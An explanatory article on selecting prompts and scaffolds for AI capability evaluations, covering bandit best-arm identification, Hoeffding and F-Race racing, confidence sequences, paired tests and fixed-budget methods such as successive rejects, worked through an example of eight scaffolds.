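# Choosing among prompts and scaffolds in AI capability evaluations with racing and early elimination

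## The selection problem and the terms it needs

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or a simulated computer network to break into, then grades the results and reports a success rate. That rate depends on the model and on the evaluator's choices, including how the prompt is worded, whether the model may run code, how many attempts it gets, and what happens to its notes between steps.

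Elicitation is the search for decisions that bring the ability out. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines it as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, to measure them at the level the evaluation is about. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, tools such as a command line or a Python interpreter, drawing several answers and keeping the best, having copies of the model criticise each other's work, and putting the model inside a scaffold. A scaffold, or harness, is the program around a model that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools and manages its memory. Any of these techniques, or any combination of them, is a candidate, and the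 pool is the set of candidates an evaluator has to choose from. A run is one attempt by the model at one task with one candidate.

Scaffolds matter because a language model keeps no memory between calls. The scaffold has to put whatever the model needs from the previous step back into its input. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh every time it moved. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old history instead of deleting it raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI sells the interface that offers those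 two settings, so it had an interest in this result. But ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, later found a difference in the same direction with the newer GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% against 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

A model may misread a task or refuse it, and rewording the prompt can fix either problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim is really about a testing configuration if it omits the elicitation method.

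### The most a model can do, and what it usually does

Evaluators want to measure either a model's typical performance or an upper bound on its performance, and they should spend their runs differently for each. Someone about to deploy a model in a customer-service product wants its typical performance with that product's prompt and tools. If the concern is misuse, the evaluator wants an upper bound, which is how well the model could perform for a person who put effort into getting good results from it.

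*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses the upper bound. The developer picks tasks that represent a dangerous ability and sets a threshold score. If the model stays under it, the developer argues that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the ability, so no special safeguards are necessary. The weakness in this argument is that a failure shows only that this prompt and scaffold did not bring out the ability, whereas a success shows that the ability is there. If the evaluator dropped a better scaffold from the pool after a few unlucky tasks, the model may stay under the threshold only for that reason.

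To estimate the upper bound of a model's capability, an evaluator needs the maximum score over the candidate prompts and scaffolds, so choosing well among them is part of the measurement. An evaluator who wants to know typical performance should instead take the scaffold that users will have and use the runs to measure it precisely. Searching for the best of fifty candidates would only move the estimate away from the performance users see.

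The maximum also depends on which candidates are in the pool and on the run length (the tokens, steps or time that each run may use). Even a faultless choice from the pool therefore gives only a lower bound on what someone could get out of the model with methods that nobody tried. Shah and colleagues concede that a real attacker may put in much more effort than the developer's testers. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), addresses this by scaling elicitation to the resources of the actors in the threat model.

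### The problem in symbols

The evaluator is choosing among K candidates. Each run produces a score between 0 and 1. On a pass-or-fail task, the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Candidate k has a true mean score μₖ, averaged over the tasks and over the randomness in the model's answers. The evaluator can only estimate these means from runs.

Number the candidates so that candidate 1 is the best. The gap of candidate k is

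Δₖ = μ₁ − μₖ.

The selection budget is the total number or cost of runs set aside for choosing a candidate. After spending it, the evaluator names one candidate, j. Her simple regret is j's gap, μ₁ − μⱼ, which is zero if she found the best candidate.

Suppose an evaluator has eight scaffolds and 100 pass-or-fail tasks. One scaffold has a true success rate of 60%, another 50%, and the other six 40% each. The gaps to the best scaffold are 10 percentage points for the runner-up and 20 for each of the other six. Trying every scaffold on every task takes 800 runs, and 600 of those go to the six weakest scaffolds. If the evaluator picks a scaffold at random, her expected simple regret is about 16 points. If she picks the 50% scaffold, her simple regret is 10 points, and she will conclude that the model solves 50% of such tasks when it can solve 60%.

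Early elimination is meant to reduce those 600 runs. Dropping the six weak scaffolds after 20 tasks each would bring the total down to 320 runs, but after 20 tasks the evaluator cannot be sure which six are weak. If the scaffolds succeed and fail independently of one another, any given 40% scaffold has about a 13% chance of being level with or ahead of the 60% one at that point, and the chance that at least one of the six is level or ahead is higher.

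### The same problem in bandit theory

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades as the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A player faces K arms, each of which pays out at random with an unknown mean, and uses the payouts so far to choose which arm to pull next. In best-arm identification, the player's only task is to name the arm with the highest mean after the last pull. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats each prompt as an arm, and the same approach applies to scaffolds without change.

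| Evaluation | Bandit theory | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of candidates | Set of arms | Eight scaffolds |
| Run | Pull | One scaffold's attempt at one task |
| Score | Reward | 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure |
| True success rate μₖ | Mean reward | 0.6, 0.5 and six of 0.4 |
| Selection budget | Number of pulls | At most 800 runs |

Most of the famous bandit algorithms are designed to maximize the total reward collected along the way, which is a different problem from selection. Maximizing this reward is equivalent to minimizing the cumulative regret, which is the sum, over all pulls so far, of the gap of the arm pulled. The best known of these algorithms is UCB, for upper confidence bound. At each step it pulls the arm with the highest sum of observed average and uncertainty bonus, and an arm's bonus shrinks as it is pulled more. As a result, most of UCB's pulls soon go to whichever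 arm looks best.

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) explains the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial with severely ill patients, every wrong treatment harms somebody, so cumulative regret is the measure that matters. A cosmetics firm tests several formulas for a cream before selling one, and only the formula it sells matters. Choosing a scaffold is like choosing the cream, because a failed run costs about as much as a successful one and nobody benefits from successes during the search.

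They also prove that the two aims pull against each other. Take any method whose expected cumulative regret after n pulls stays below a constant times some function ε(n), whatever the arms' success rates. Then for any set of three or more pass-or-fail arms with distinct success rates below 1, there is an ordering of the arms for which the expected simple regret is at least

(Δ/2) · e^(−D·ε(n)),

where Δ is the smallest gap and D a constant that depends on the arms. The smaller ε(n), the larger this floor. Good reward-maximising methods achieve ε(n) = ln n, and the floor then falls only as a power of n. Pulling all arms equally often and naming the one with the best average does better in the long run, because its expected simple regret falls exponentially in n. The reason is fairly intuitive. A method that guards its cumulative regret has to leave an arm nearly alone once it looks bad. Now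 and then the best arm opens with a string of failures, and the method then pulls it too seldom to find out its mistake.

It is less clear how much this should worry an evaluator with 800 runs. Bubeck and colleagues warn that the theorem is about large n, and they show by analysis and simulation that UCB can beat equal allocation when n is small or moderate. Their guarantee for equal allocation is also loose at this scale. After each scaffold has run 100 tasks, the guaranteed chance of choosing the 50% scaffold is at most e^(−1), or 37%, while the actual chance is about 8% if the scaffolds' results are independent. The better objection to UCB is that it optimises a quantity the evaluator doesn't care about.

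Evaluations depart from the usual assumptions of bandit theory in two other ways. The theory usually takes each arm's rewards to be independent of the other arms', whereas an evaluator normally runs all the candidates on the same tasks, and a hard task is hard for most of them. This helps, because differences between candidates are less noisy when measured on shared tasks than on separate samples. The theory also usually measures the budget in pulls, but some runs cost more than others. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, point out that equal numbers of evaluations can cost quite different amounts, and they give each configuration its own cost.

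### Fixed confidence and fixed budget

An evaluator can set the risk of error in advance and do as many runs as that requires, or set the number of runs and accept the risk of error that results.

With a fixed-confidence procedure, the evaluator sets a tolerated failure rate δ, say 5%, and keeps sampling until the data justify a choice at that level. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such a procedure δ-correct if the probability that it stops and names a wrong arm is at most δ. Researchers judge it by how soon it stops. With a fixed-budget procedure, she sets a number of runs B, uses at most that many, and names a candidate at the end without having to certify that the choice is right. Researchers judge it by its probability of error, or its expected simple regret, when the budget runs out. *Tight (Lower)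 Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (Carpentier and Locatelli, 2016) describes fixed confidence as a problem of when to stop and fixed budget as a problem of how to allocate a given resource.

Balagopalan and colleagues show that the fixed-budget problem is no harder than the fixed-confidence one, up to logarithmic factors, by converting a fixed-confidence procedure into a fixed-budget one. The original procedure needs A·ln(1/δ) + C runs, where A and C depend on the gaps between the arms. If the evaluator knew A and C, she could choose the δ that just fits her budget, run the procedure, and name an arbitrary arm if it had not stopped when the budget ran out. Her probability of error would be at most 2δ. Because she does not know A and C, the algorithm divides the budget into stages. It starts with a very small δ, stops the procedure if it exceeds the stage's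 share of the budget, and raises δ from stage to stage until one attempt finishes.

Most evaluators have a fixed budget. A fixed-confidence procedure also suits them poorly because it needs far more samples when two candidates are nearly equal. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) gives the usual measure of difficulty, the sum of 1/Δₖ² over all candidates but the best. For the eight scaffolds, this is 100 + 150 = 250. If the runner-up's score rises from 50% to 59%, the sum becomes 10,150, about forty times as much, while the harm from choosing the runner-up shrinks from ten points to one. An evaluator who only wants a good estimate of the maximum should not spend samples telling the two apart.

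One option is to require that the chosen candidate be within a margin ε of the best with probability 1 − δ. *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (2023) adopts this criterion for its fixed-confidence setting. Another is to judge by simple regret, the difference in true score between the best candidate and the chosen one, so that choosing a candidate close to the best counts as only a small error. Xie and colleagues instead assign runs a penalty in units of benchmark score, and the evaluator stops when the expected gain from further testing is smaller than the penalty.

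### The benchmark and the tasks it stands for

"The best scaffold" is ambiguous unless the tasks are specified. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, an early 2026 summary of a report by the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that universe. Two scaffolds around one model can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST notes of two models.

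Whether exhaustive testing is enough therefore depends on the aim. If the aim is to find the best scaffold on these 100 tasks, and the evaluator counts one recorded result per scaffold and task, 800 runs settle the question. But the example's 60%, 50% and 40% are rates over the wider population of tasks, which 100 tasks can only estimate. That is why the second-best scaffold has an 8% chance of scoring higher than the best one even when the evaluator drops no scaffold early. A safety argument needs to cover the wider population, because attackers will not confine themselves to the benchmark.

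Experiments on selection methods mostly have to use the narrower target. Xie and colleagues define their aim as the expected score on the underlying distribution of examples, but that score can't be observed even with complete data, so their experiments use the average over the full benchmark instead. A method with zero regret by this standard has matched the result of exhaustive testing, including any errors in that result.

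### Three things called early stopping

Researchers use "early stopping" for at least three different economies.

Racing tests candidates side by side on a growing set of tasks and drops a candidate once the evidence against it is strong enough, which can happen after only a few tasks. Dropping a candidate doesn't change any true success rates, but it risks false elimination, the loss of the candidate with the highest true success rate in the pool. In the example, losing the 60% scaffold lowers the true success rate of the final choice by at least ten points, however carefully the evaluator tests the rest. Running more tasks before dropping candidates makes false elimination less likely.

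Limiting a run's steps, tokens or time changes what is being measured. A scaffold's success rate after 20 steps is a different quantity from its success rate after 200, and the candidates may rank differently on the two. ARC Prize's results suggest how much a gap can change. It tested GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons and so affects run length, though the two are not the same. The difference between the two harnesses was about 80 points at low effort and 36 at the maximum. Running more tasks does not fix this problem. If an evaluator gives every scaffold 20 steps on ten tasks and drops the worse half, and a good scaffold is among those dropped, she cannot tell from the scores whether bad luck or the step limit was responsible.

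An evaluator also has to decide when to stop looking for new candidates, which fixes the pool. Shi and colleagues treat generating prompts and selecting among them as separate stages, and observe that most earlier work focused on generating them. Bandit theory also has a version of this problem, in which the player draws from infinitely many arms, a supply that *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) calls a reservoir. With a fixed pool, simple regret compares the chosen candidate with the best one in the pool, so it can be zero even if a much better scaffold has yet to be written. An evaluator who saves runs by dropping weak candidates can use them to test the survivors more thoroughly or to try new candidates, but only new candidates can help if the whole pool is poor.

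## Racing with confidence bounds and statistical tests

A race needs a rule for deciding when the evidence against a candidate is strong enough to drop it. The classical rule puts an interval around each candidate's average score and drops a candidate once its whole interval lies below another's. This keeps the best candidate in the race with a stated probability, but it rarely drops any candidates when there are only 100 tasks. Later methods either provide the same guarantee with fewer tasks or accept a weaker one.

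### The Hoeffding race

*Hoeffding Races* (Maron and Moore, 1994) introduced the method to choose among machine-learning models. Most of its problems had 95 models, and testing every model on every data point took a lot of computation. An evaluator can use the same method with scaffolds instead of models and tasks instead of data points. In each round, she draws a task at random, runs every remaining candidate on it, updates the averages and intervals, and drops any candidate the rule eliminates. The race ends when one candidate is left or the tasks run out.

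The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality. Take n independent scores between 0 and 1, with true mean μ and observed average m. The chance that m is more than h away from μ is at most

2 · e^(−2nh²).

Setting this equal to a tolerated error δ′ and solving for h gives a half-width of √(ln(2/δ′) / 2n). The inequality assumes nothing about the scores except their range.

The error δ′ covers one candidate at one moment, but a race with K candidates and N tasks relies on K·N such intervals. The union bound deals with this. It states that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances. If each interval misses with probability at most δ/(KN), then all of them hold throughout the race with probability at least 1 − δ. The half-width after n tasks becomes

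h(n) = √( ln(2KN/δ) / 2n ).

The evaluator drops a candidate when its average plus h(n) is below another candidate's average minus h(n), that is, when it trails by more than 2h(n).

The best candidate, candidate 1, survives with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose every interval contains its true mean at every look. The top of candidate 1's interval is then at least μ₁, and the bottom of any other candidate k's interval is at most μₖ, which is no higher than μ₁. No other interval can lie wholly above candidate 1's, so the evaluator never drops candidate 1. It can be dropped only if at least one interval misses its true mean, which happens with probability at most δ. This bound is conservative because it counts every miss, and most misses would not eliminate candidate 1. Maron and Moore call it "extremely pessimistic".

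In the running example, with eight scaffolds, 100 tasks and δ = 0.05, the half-width after all 100 tasks is √(ln 32,000 / 200), or about 0.23. If the 60% scaffold and a 40% one score exactly their true rates, their intervals run from 0.37 to 0.83 and from 0.17 to 0.63, which overlap, so both stay. A scaffold would have to trail the leader by about 46 points to be eliminated at that point. During the first 20 tasks the half-width is above 0.5, so the evaluator could not drop a scaffold that had failed every task even if another had passed every task.

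The correction for 800 intervals explains only part of this. With one candidate and one look, Hoeffding's half-width would be 0.14, and a scaffold would still have to trail by 27 points to be eliminated. The usual normal approximation gives a half-width of about 0.10 for the same data. Most of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible distribution of scores.

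In Maron and Moore's experiments, the savings from racing depended on how similarly the models performed. With δ at 0.01, racing needed 15,637 queries instead of 92,340 on a robot-control problem and left 6 of the 95 models. On a problem about shots in pool, where the models performed similarly, 75 of the 95 survived and racing saved only a tenth of the queries. On all six problems, the survivors included the model that exhaustive testing would have picked.

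### Successive elimination and the cost of small gaps

The Hoeffding race needs a maximum number of tasks, because N appears in the half-width. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, remove that requirement with an algorithm they call successive elimination. It samples every surviving arm once per round and uses the half-width

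h(t) = √( ln(cKt²/δ) / t )

after t rounds, with a constant c just above 4. The t² inside the logarithm gives each later look a smaller share of the error. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum, the shares stay within δ however long the race goes on. The proof of survival is otherwise the same as before.

Leaving a race open-ended widens the confidence intervals. With eight scaffolds, the formula gives a half-width of 0.40 after 100 tasks. Part of that width is unnecessary, because Hoeffding's inequality would allow 2t instead of t in the denominator, which would reduce the half-width to 0.28.

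The algorithm also makes it possible to work out how long a race takes. While the intervals hold, a candidate with gap Δₖ trails in the observed averages by at least Δₖ − 2h(t). It is therefore out once h(t) has fallen to a quarter of its gap. Since h(t) shrinks roughly as 1/√t, this takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/Δₖ², with a logarithmic factor. Even-Dar and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total number of runs is at most a constant times

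Σ ln(K/(δΔₖ)) / Δₖ²,

summed over every candidate except the best. Halving a gap roughly quadruples the runs needed to settle it.

A Hoeffding race would need about 2,740 tasks to separate all eight scaffolds in the example, assuming each scaffold scores at its true rate. It would eliminate each scaffold with a true rate of 40% after about 680 tasks and use about 9,600 runs in total. That is less than half the 21,900 runs needed to test every scaffold on every task, but far more than the evaluator's budget of 800. If the runner-up's true rate were 59% instead of 50%, the race would need about 370,000 tasks.

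Real pools can be much harder than the eight scaffolds, for which the sum of 1/Δₖ² is 250. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024) reports sums of 107,445 for 205 prompts on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and 66,284 for 177 prompts on PIQA, which contains questions about everyday physics. The sum was only 966 for 154 different models on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. Finding the best GSM8K prompt by the Hoeffding rule would take more than three million runs, while running every prompt on all of the paper's 784 questions takes 160,720. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper evaluation methods, also warns that separating close models may require almost the full benchmark.

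Even-Dar and colleagues also let the evaluator settle for any candidate within a margin ε of the best. She stops once the surviving candidates have had enough runs to guarantee that margin, then picks the leader. With a margin of 10 points, their simplest method tests every candidate equally often and takes about 2,300 runs for each of eight scaffolds. Their improved method, median elimination, drops the worse half of the pool in each round and needs the fewest possible runs up to a constant factor. That constant is so large that the first round alone would take about 31,000 runs per scaffold.

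### Bounds that use the variance

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores that fit the range, half of them 0 and half of them 1. If the scores vary less, a bound that uses the observed variance can be narrower. A common form of this empirical Bernstein bound has the half-width

√( 2v · ln(3/δ′) / n ) + 3 · ln(3/δ′) / n,

where v is the variance of the observed scores. When v is small, most of the width is in the second term, which falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. A race with these intervals is a Bernstein race.

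For pass-or-fail tasks, any gain from the Bernstein interval comes late. A scaffold with success rate μ has variance μ(1 − μ), which is 0.24 at both 40% and 60%, close to the maximum of 0.25. At these rates, the first term offers almost no gain, and the second widens the interval. At a 5% success rate, the variance is only 0.05, but with eight candidates and 100 looks, the second term alone is 0.32 after 100 tasks, compared with 0.23 for the whole bound in the plain Hoeffding race. The Bernstein interval becomes narrower for these scaffolds only after nearly 800 tasks. It is better suited to long benchmarks with very low or very high success rates, or to partial-credit scores that cluster together.

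### Repeated looks and confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of covering the true value at a single sample size that the evaluator fixes before seeing any data. A race violates this condition because the evaluator checks the intervals after every task and eliminates a candidate the first time two intervals stop overlapping.

If two scaffolds are equally good, the difference between their averages has a 5% chance of appearing significant at any single look. The chance that it appears significant at least once is higher if the evaluator looks after every task, because each look is another opportunity for a false positive. If she continued forever, she would be certain to declare a difference, because the difference divided by its standard error eventually passes any fixed threshold (the law of the iterated logarithm). *Time-uniform central limit theory and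 asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes looking at the data to decide the sample size as a well-known form of p-hacking.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Ranking methods designed for a single check, with a nominal error rate of 5%, produced at least one false result in 30% to 51% of the simulations.

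The union bound in the Hoeffding race corrects for this by dividing the allowed error probability among all the looks in advance. But it treats each look as a separate chance to be wrong, even though the average after 61 tasks is nearly the same as the average after 60. A confidence sequence accounts for that overlap. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and with probability at least 1 − α they all contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore look as often as she likes and stop for any reason. Tests with this property are usually called anytime valid (*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, 2026).

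Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive several such sequences. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest has the half-width

0.85 · √( (ln ln(2t) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/α)) / t )

after t tasks. The double logarithm is the charge for looking forever, and it grows extremely slowly. If the evaluator splits δ = 0.05 equally over eight scaffolds, the half-width after 100 tasks is again about 0.23, but she no longer has to stop at 100. In a longer race, a 40% scaffold would leave after about 530 tasks instead of 680.

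Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only to people who need a simple closed form. Their best confidence sequences are at most twice as wide as an ordinary one-look interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. They also derive an empirical Bernstein version, which uses the variance and stays valid when the evaluator looks at the results repeatedly.

### Comparing candidates on the same tasks

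All the intervals so far describe one candidate at a time. The evaluator needs to know the difference between two candidates, which is less noisy on shared tasks. How much less depends on how strongly their results correlate. For scores X and Y with correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is

Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2ρ · √(Var(X) · Var(Y)).

If one scaffold solves 60% of tasks and another solves 40%, the per-task variance of each is 0.24. If their results are independent, the per-task variance of the difference is 0.48, and its mean over 100 tasks has a standard error of 6.9 points. The true gap of 20 points then gives an expected z-score of about 2.9. If their results on the same task have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the difference falls to 0.192 and the expected z-score rises to about 4.6. Reaching that z-score with independent results would take 250 tasks.

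A correlation of 0.6 is close to the maximum for these two scaffolds. The maximum is 0.67, which would mean that the weaker scaffold never passes a task that the stronger one fails. Randomness in the model's answers lowers the correlation, since a scaffold may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. At a correlation of 0.3, the z-score would be about 3.5.

A Hoeffding race does not benefit from pairing, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the score differences. The difference between two pass-or-fail scores can be −1, 0 or 1 whatever the correlation between them. To benefit from pairing and keep a guarantee, the evaluator needs a bound that depends on how often the scaffolds disagree.

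Khosravi and Huo built such a test for models on a leaderboard, and it can also compare scaffolds. They imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and, on every task, bets a fixed fraction λ of what she has that scaffold A will outscore scaffold B. Her money is multiplied by 1 + λ if only A passes and by 1 − λ if only B passes, and it stays the same if both pass or both fail. When A is no better than B, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the chance that her money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however often the results are checked. The best stake depends on the unknown gap between the scaffolds, so Khosravi and Huo average over five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%.

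The evaluator can drop any of the eight scaffolds once a bet against it reaches 7/0.05 = 140 units. Only seven of the bets are against the best scaffold, so the chance of dropping it is at most 5%. If the results of the 60% and 40% scaffolds have a correlation of 0.6, 100 tasks should include about 22 that only the 60% scaffold passes and about 2 that only the 40% scaffold passes. If results arrive in those proportions, the bet against the 40% scaffold reaches 140 units after about 85 tasks, compared with about 170 if the two scaffolds' results were independent.

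Khosravi and Huo certify a range of possible ranks for every model instead of identifying only the best one. With eight models, this involves 56 ordered comparisons, and a plain correction for that many comparisons would raise the threshold to 1,120 units. They make the correction less strict by testing whole orderings of the models, since many combinations of pairwise results are logically impossible.

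For the guarantee to hold, the evaluator has to fix the pool in advance and run every surviving candidate on each task. On a fixed benchmark, she also has to run the tasks in random order, because if the easiest tasks come first, they could favour a scaffold that does worse on later ones. If she only wants the best scaffold on those particular 100 tasks, Khosravi and Huo adjust the odds of the bets as the tasks run out, because a scaffold that is far behind with ten tasks left may be unable to catch up.

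### F-Race and irace

Researchers who tune optimisation software have mostly used statistical tests without that kind of guarantee. *A Racing Algorithm for Configuring Metaheuristics* (Birattari, Stützle and colleagues, 2002) proposed their best-known method, F-Race. A metaheuristic is a general search method with settings that the user has to choose. The paper tested F-Race on the settings of one such method, an ant-colony algorithm that looks for short routes through a list of cities.

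F-Race treats each problem instance as a block, which is the set of all candidates' results on that instance. It ranks the candidates within each block from best to worst and gives tied candidates the average of their ranks. Ranking removes differences between instances that affect every candidate, such as a route through 1,000 cities being longer than one through 100.

After each new block F-Race applies the Friedman test, which asks whether the ranks differ more than chance would explain. With K surviving candidates and n tasks, let r be a candidate's rank on one task and Rₖ the sum of candidate k's ranks. The test statistic is

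T = (K − 1) · Σ (Rₖ − n(K + 1)/2)² / ( Σ r² − nK(K + 1)²/4 ),

where the first sum is over candidates and the second over all candidates and tasks. If every ordering is equally likely on every task, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. If T is below the chosen cutoff, every candidate stays. Otherwise F-Race compares the leader with each of the others and drops those that are significantly worse.

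The method also works for pass-or-fail tasks. If three of eight scaffolds pass a task, they share rank 2 and the five that fail share rank 6. However many pass, a scaffold that passes is K/2 places above one that fails, so the rank sums put the scaffolds in the same order as their success rates. A task that all of them pass or all of them fail doesn't affect T.

Birattari and colleagues chose ranks because a race makes decisions on very small samples, where they doubted the assumptions behind the t-test. But the chi-squared approximation is also poor on such samples. With two scaffolds, the Friedman statistic reduces to (a − b)²/(a + b), where a is the number of tasks that only the first scaffold passes and b is the number that only the second passes. If the same scaffold passes all of the first four tasks on which they differ, the statistic is 4, just above the 5% cutoff of 3.84, but two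 equally good scaffolds would produce this result one time in eight.

Later versions put F-Race inside a search for new candidates. *Improvement Strategies for the F-Race algorithm* (Balaprakash, Birattari and Stützle, 2007) introduced an iterated form, which runs a race, generates new candidates that resemble the survivors, and races again. The software package irace implements this procedure and offers the paired t-test as an alternative to the Friedman test. The paired t-test divides the average difference between two candidates by its standard error, computed from the differences on individual tasks. Unlike ranks, it keeps the size of each difference, which matters when tasks give partial credit. Someone who cares about the mean score may prefer it, because a candidate can rank well by winning narrowly on most tasks and still have a low average after a few large losses.

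### What a guarantee costs on 100 tasks

F-Race and irace repeat their tests as results come in. Unless the user corrects for the repeated tests and the number of candidates, a 5% significance level does not mean a 5% chance of eliminating the best candidate. The level is a tuning parameter that controls how soon the race drops candidates.

Practitioners accept this deliberately. *CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager et al., 2025) races prompts with a paired t-test and does not correct for multiple testing, because a more conservative test would eliminate fewer candidates early. The running example largely supports this reasoning. The table assumes that the scaffolds score at their true rates. The last column shows how many runs each rule would still give the six 40% scaffolds, out of the 600 in exhaustive testing.

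| Rule | Tasks before a 40% scaffold leaves | Error guarantee at every look | Runs on the six weak scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding race | About 680 | Yes | 600 |
| Confidence sequence for each scaffold | About 530 | Yes | 600 |
| Paired bets, independent results | About 170 | Yes | 600 |
| Paired bets, correlation 0.6 | About 85 | Yes | 510 |
| Paired t-test without correction, correlation 0.6 | About 20 | No | 120 |

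The best of the guaranteed rules saves only 90 runs, while the uncorrected test saves 480. With several thousand tasks, the guaranteed rules would save many runs, but few agent evaluations have that many tasks.

The errors of an uncorrected race are also less harmful than its inflated error rate suggests, because the rate is highest when two candidates are nearly equal and the simple regret is small. The more harmful mistakes involve moderate gaps and very early tests. Suppose only the 60% and 50% scaffolds are left and their results are independent. Of the tasks that only one of them passes, the 50% scaffold wins 40%, so it wins the first four with probability 2.6%. This is enough for the Friedman test to drop the better scaffold, and every later test adds to the risk. The evaluator can reduce the risk by requiring a minimum number of tasks before the first elimination, but she then has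 no stated bound on the remaining error. Fixed-budget procedures such as successive rejects don't use a preset error level at all.

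## Elimination under a fixed budget

In a fixed-budget procedure, the evaluator decides in advance when to make each cut, and at each one she drops the candidates with the lowest average scores, however weak the evidence against them. The theory bounds her chance of choosing the wrong candidate, but the bound depends on the gaps between the candidates' true averages, which she doesn't know.

### Successive rejects

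Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed successive rejects, which drops one candidate at a time. With K candidates and a budget of B runs, there are K − 1 cuts. Before cut k, the evaluator brings every remaining candidate up to a total of

nₖ = (B − K) / (L · (K + 1 − k))

tasks, rounded up, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. She then drops the candidate with the lowest average over all its tasks, choosing at random if several tie for last place. Her final choice is the candidate that survives the last cut. The constant L makes the total fit the budget.

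With the running example's eight scaffolds and a budget of 240 runs, L is about 2.22. The cuts come after 14, 15, 18, 21, 27, 35 and 53 tasks, and the whole procedure takes 236 runs.

The schedule follows from how the best candidate can be eliminated by mistake. Before cut k, only k − 1 candidates have been dropped, so at least one of the k truly worst remains. The evaluator can drop the best candidate at this cut only if its average is no higher than that weak candidate's. At the first cut, the weak candidate is the worst of all and has the largest gap from the best, so a few tasks are usually enough to show the difference. Later cuts involve smaller gaps, so the candidates need more tasks before each one.

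The chance that a worse scaffold outscores a better one falls exponentially with the number of tasks. For a 60% scaffold to fall behind a 40% one, luck has to cancel an average gap of 20 points over all the tasks so far. A short unlucky streak can do that over five tasks, but over fifty the bad luck has to persist. If the results are independent, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance at no more than e^(−nΔ²) after n tasks each, where Δ is the gap between the true success rates. Each extra task multiplies this bound by about 0.96 for a 20-point gap and 0.99 for a 10-point gap. The number of tasks before each cut grows in proportion to the budget, so doubling the budget roughly squares e^(−nΔ²).

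To turn this into a bound for the whole procedure, Audibert and colleagues number the candidates from best to worst and define the hardness

H₂ = the largest value of i / Δᵢ², over i = 2, …, K.

Distinguishing candidate i from the best takes a number of tasks proportional to 1/Δᵢ², so if the top i candidates are all still in the pool, testing them takes about i/Δᵢ² runs in total. H₂ is the largest of these values across candidates. In the running example, the runner-up gives 2/0.01 = 200 and the last of the 40% scaffolds gives 8/0.04 = 200, so H₂ is 200.

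The probability that successive rejects picks a wrong candidate is at most

(K(K − 1)/2) · e^(−(B − K)/(L·H₂)).

Audibert and colleagues also prove that H₂ is close to the right measure. Their result applies to any set of pass-or-fail candidates with success rates strictly between 0 and 1, even if the evaluator knows all the rates but not which candidate has which. For any procedure she uses, some assignment of the rates to the candidates makes her error probability at least about e^(−cB/H₂) for large budgets, where c depends on how close the rates come to 0 or 1.

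### Sequential halving

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced sequential halving, which makes fewer, larger cuts. The evaluator splits the budget equally over log₂K rounds, rounded up. In each round she divides that round's runs equally among the surviving candidates, then keeps the better half. In Hyperband and related methods for tuning machine-learning models, survivors usually get longer runs instead of more tasks, which changes what the scores measure.

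For eight scaffolds and 240 runs, the schedule is as follows.

| Round | Scaffolds | New tasks for each | Runs | Tasks each has run by the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 80 | 70 |

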